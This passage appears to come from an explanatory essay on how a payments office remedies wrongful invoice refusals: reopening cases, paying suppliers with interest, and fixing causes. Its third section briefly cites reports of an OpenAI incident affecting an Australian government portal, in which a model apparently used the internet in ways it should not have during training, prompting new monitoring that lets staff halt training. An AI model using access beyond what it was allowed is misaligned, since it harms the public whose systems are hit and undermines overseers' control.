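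When a decision can take away someone's income, medical care or liberty, the harm is so large that even a very small chance of error justifies a wider review. But if a reviewer only mistyped one number, the office can correct that case and check a few others by the same reviewer.

Reopening cases takes reviewers away from new requests and can unsettle decisions that people need to rely on. It may also reveal that the office paid some suppliers too much. Reopening only refusals avoids most of this difficulty, and the office can promise not to reclaim old overpayments unless the supplier was dishonest. If the office no longer has the records to check a refusal, it should normally decide in the supplier's favour, since the supplier was not at fault for losing them.

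### Paying people and changing the cause

The office should pay the invoices it finds, with interest from each payment's due date, without requiring suppliers to claim. Many suppliers who didn't appeal won't claim either. The finance director can recover the cost from the provider later, if the contract or the law allows it, but suppliers shouldn't have to wait for that dispute to end.

Compensation is harder to define when the main harm is a loss of trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed money to improve cyber defences and set up a local response taskforce. The money may prevent future harm, but it doesn't repay a measured loss or establish what the company owed.

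The Medicare incident also had several causes, and no single organisation could change them all. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform. Neither change would make anyone read a warning sooner. That requires a named person responsible for sending the warning and another, at the receiving end, responsible for confirming that it arrived.

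In the payments office, Harris shouldn't close the incident when the provider tells her it has repaired the search. She should first run the 100 saved invoices through the repaired system, then have the tester plant a few failed searches over the following month. The reviewers also need to know about the fault, because they let all 100 holds stand.
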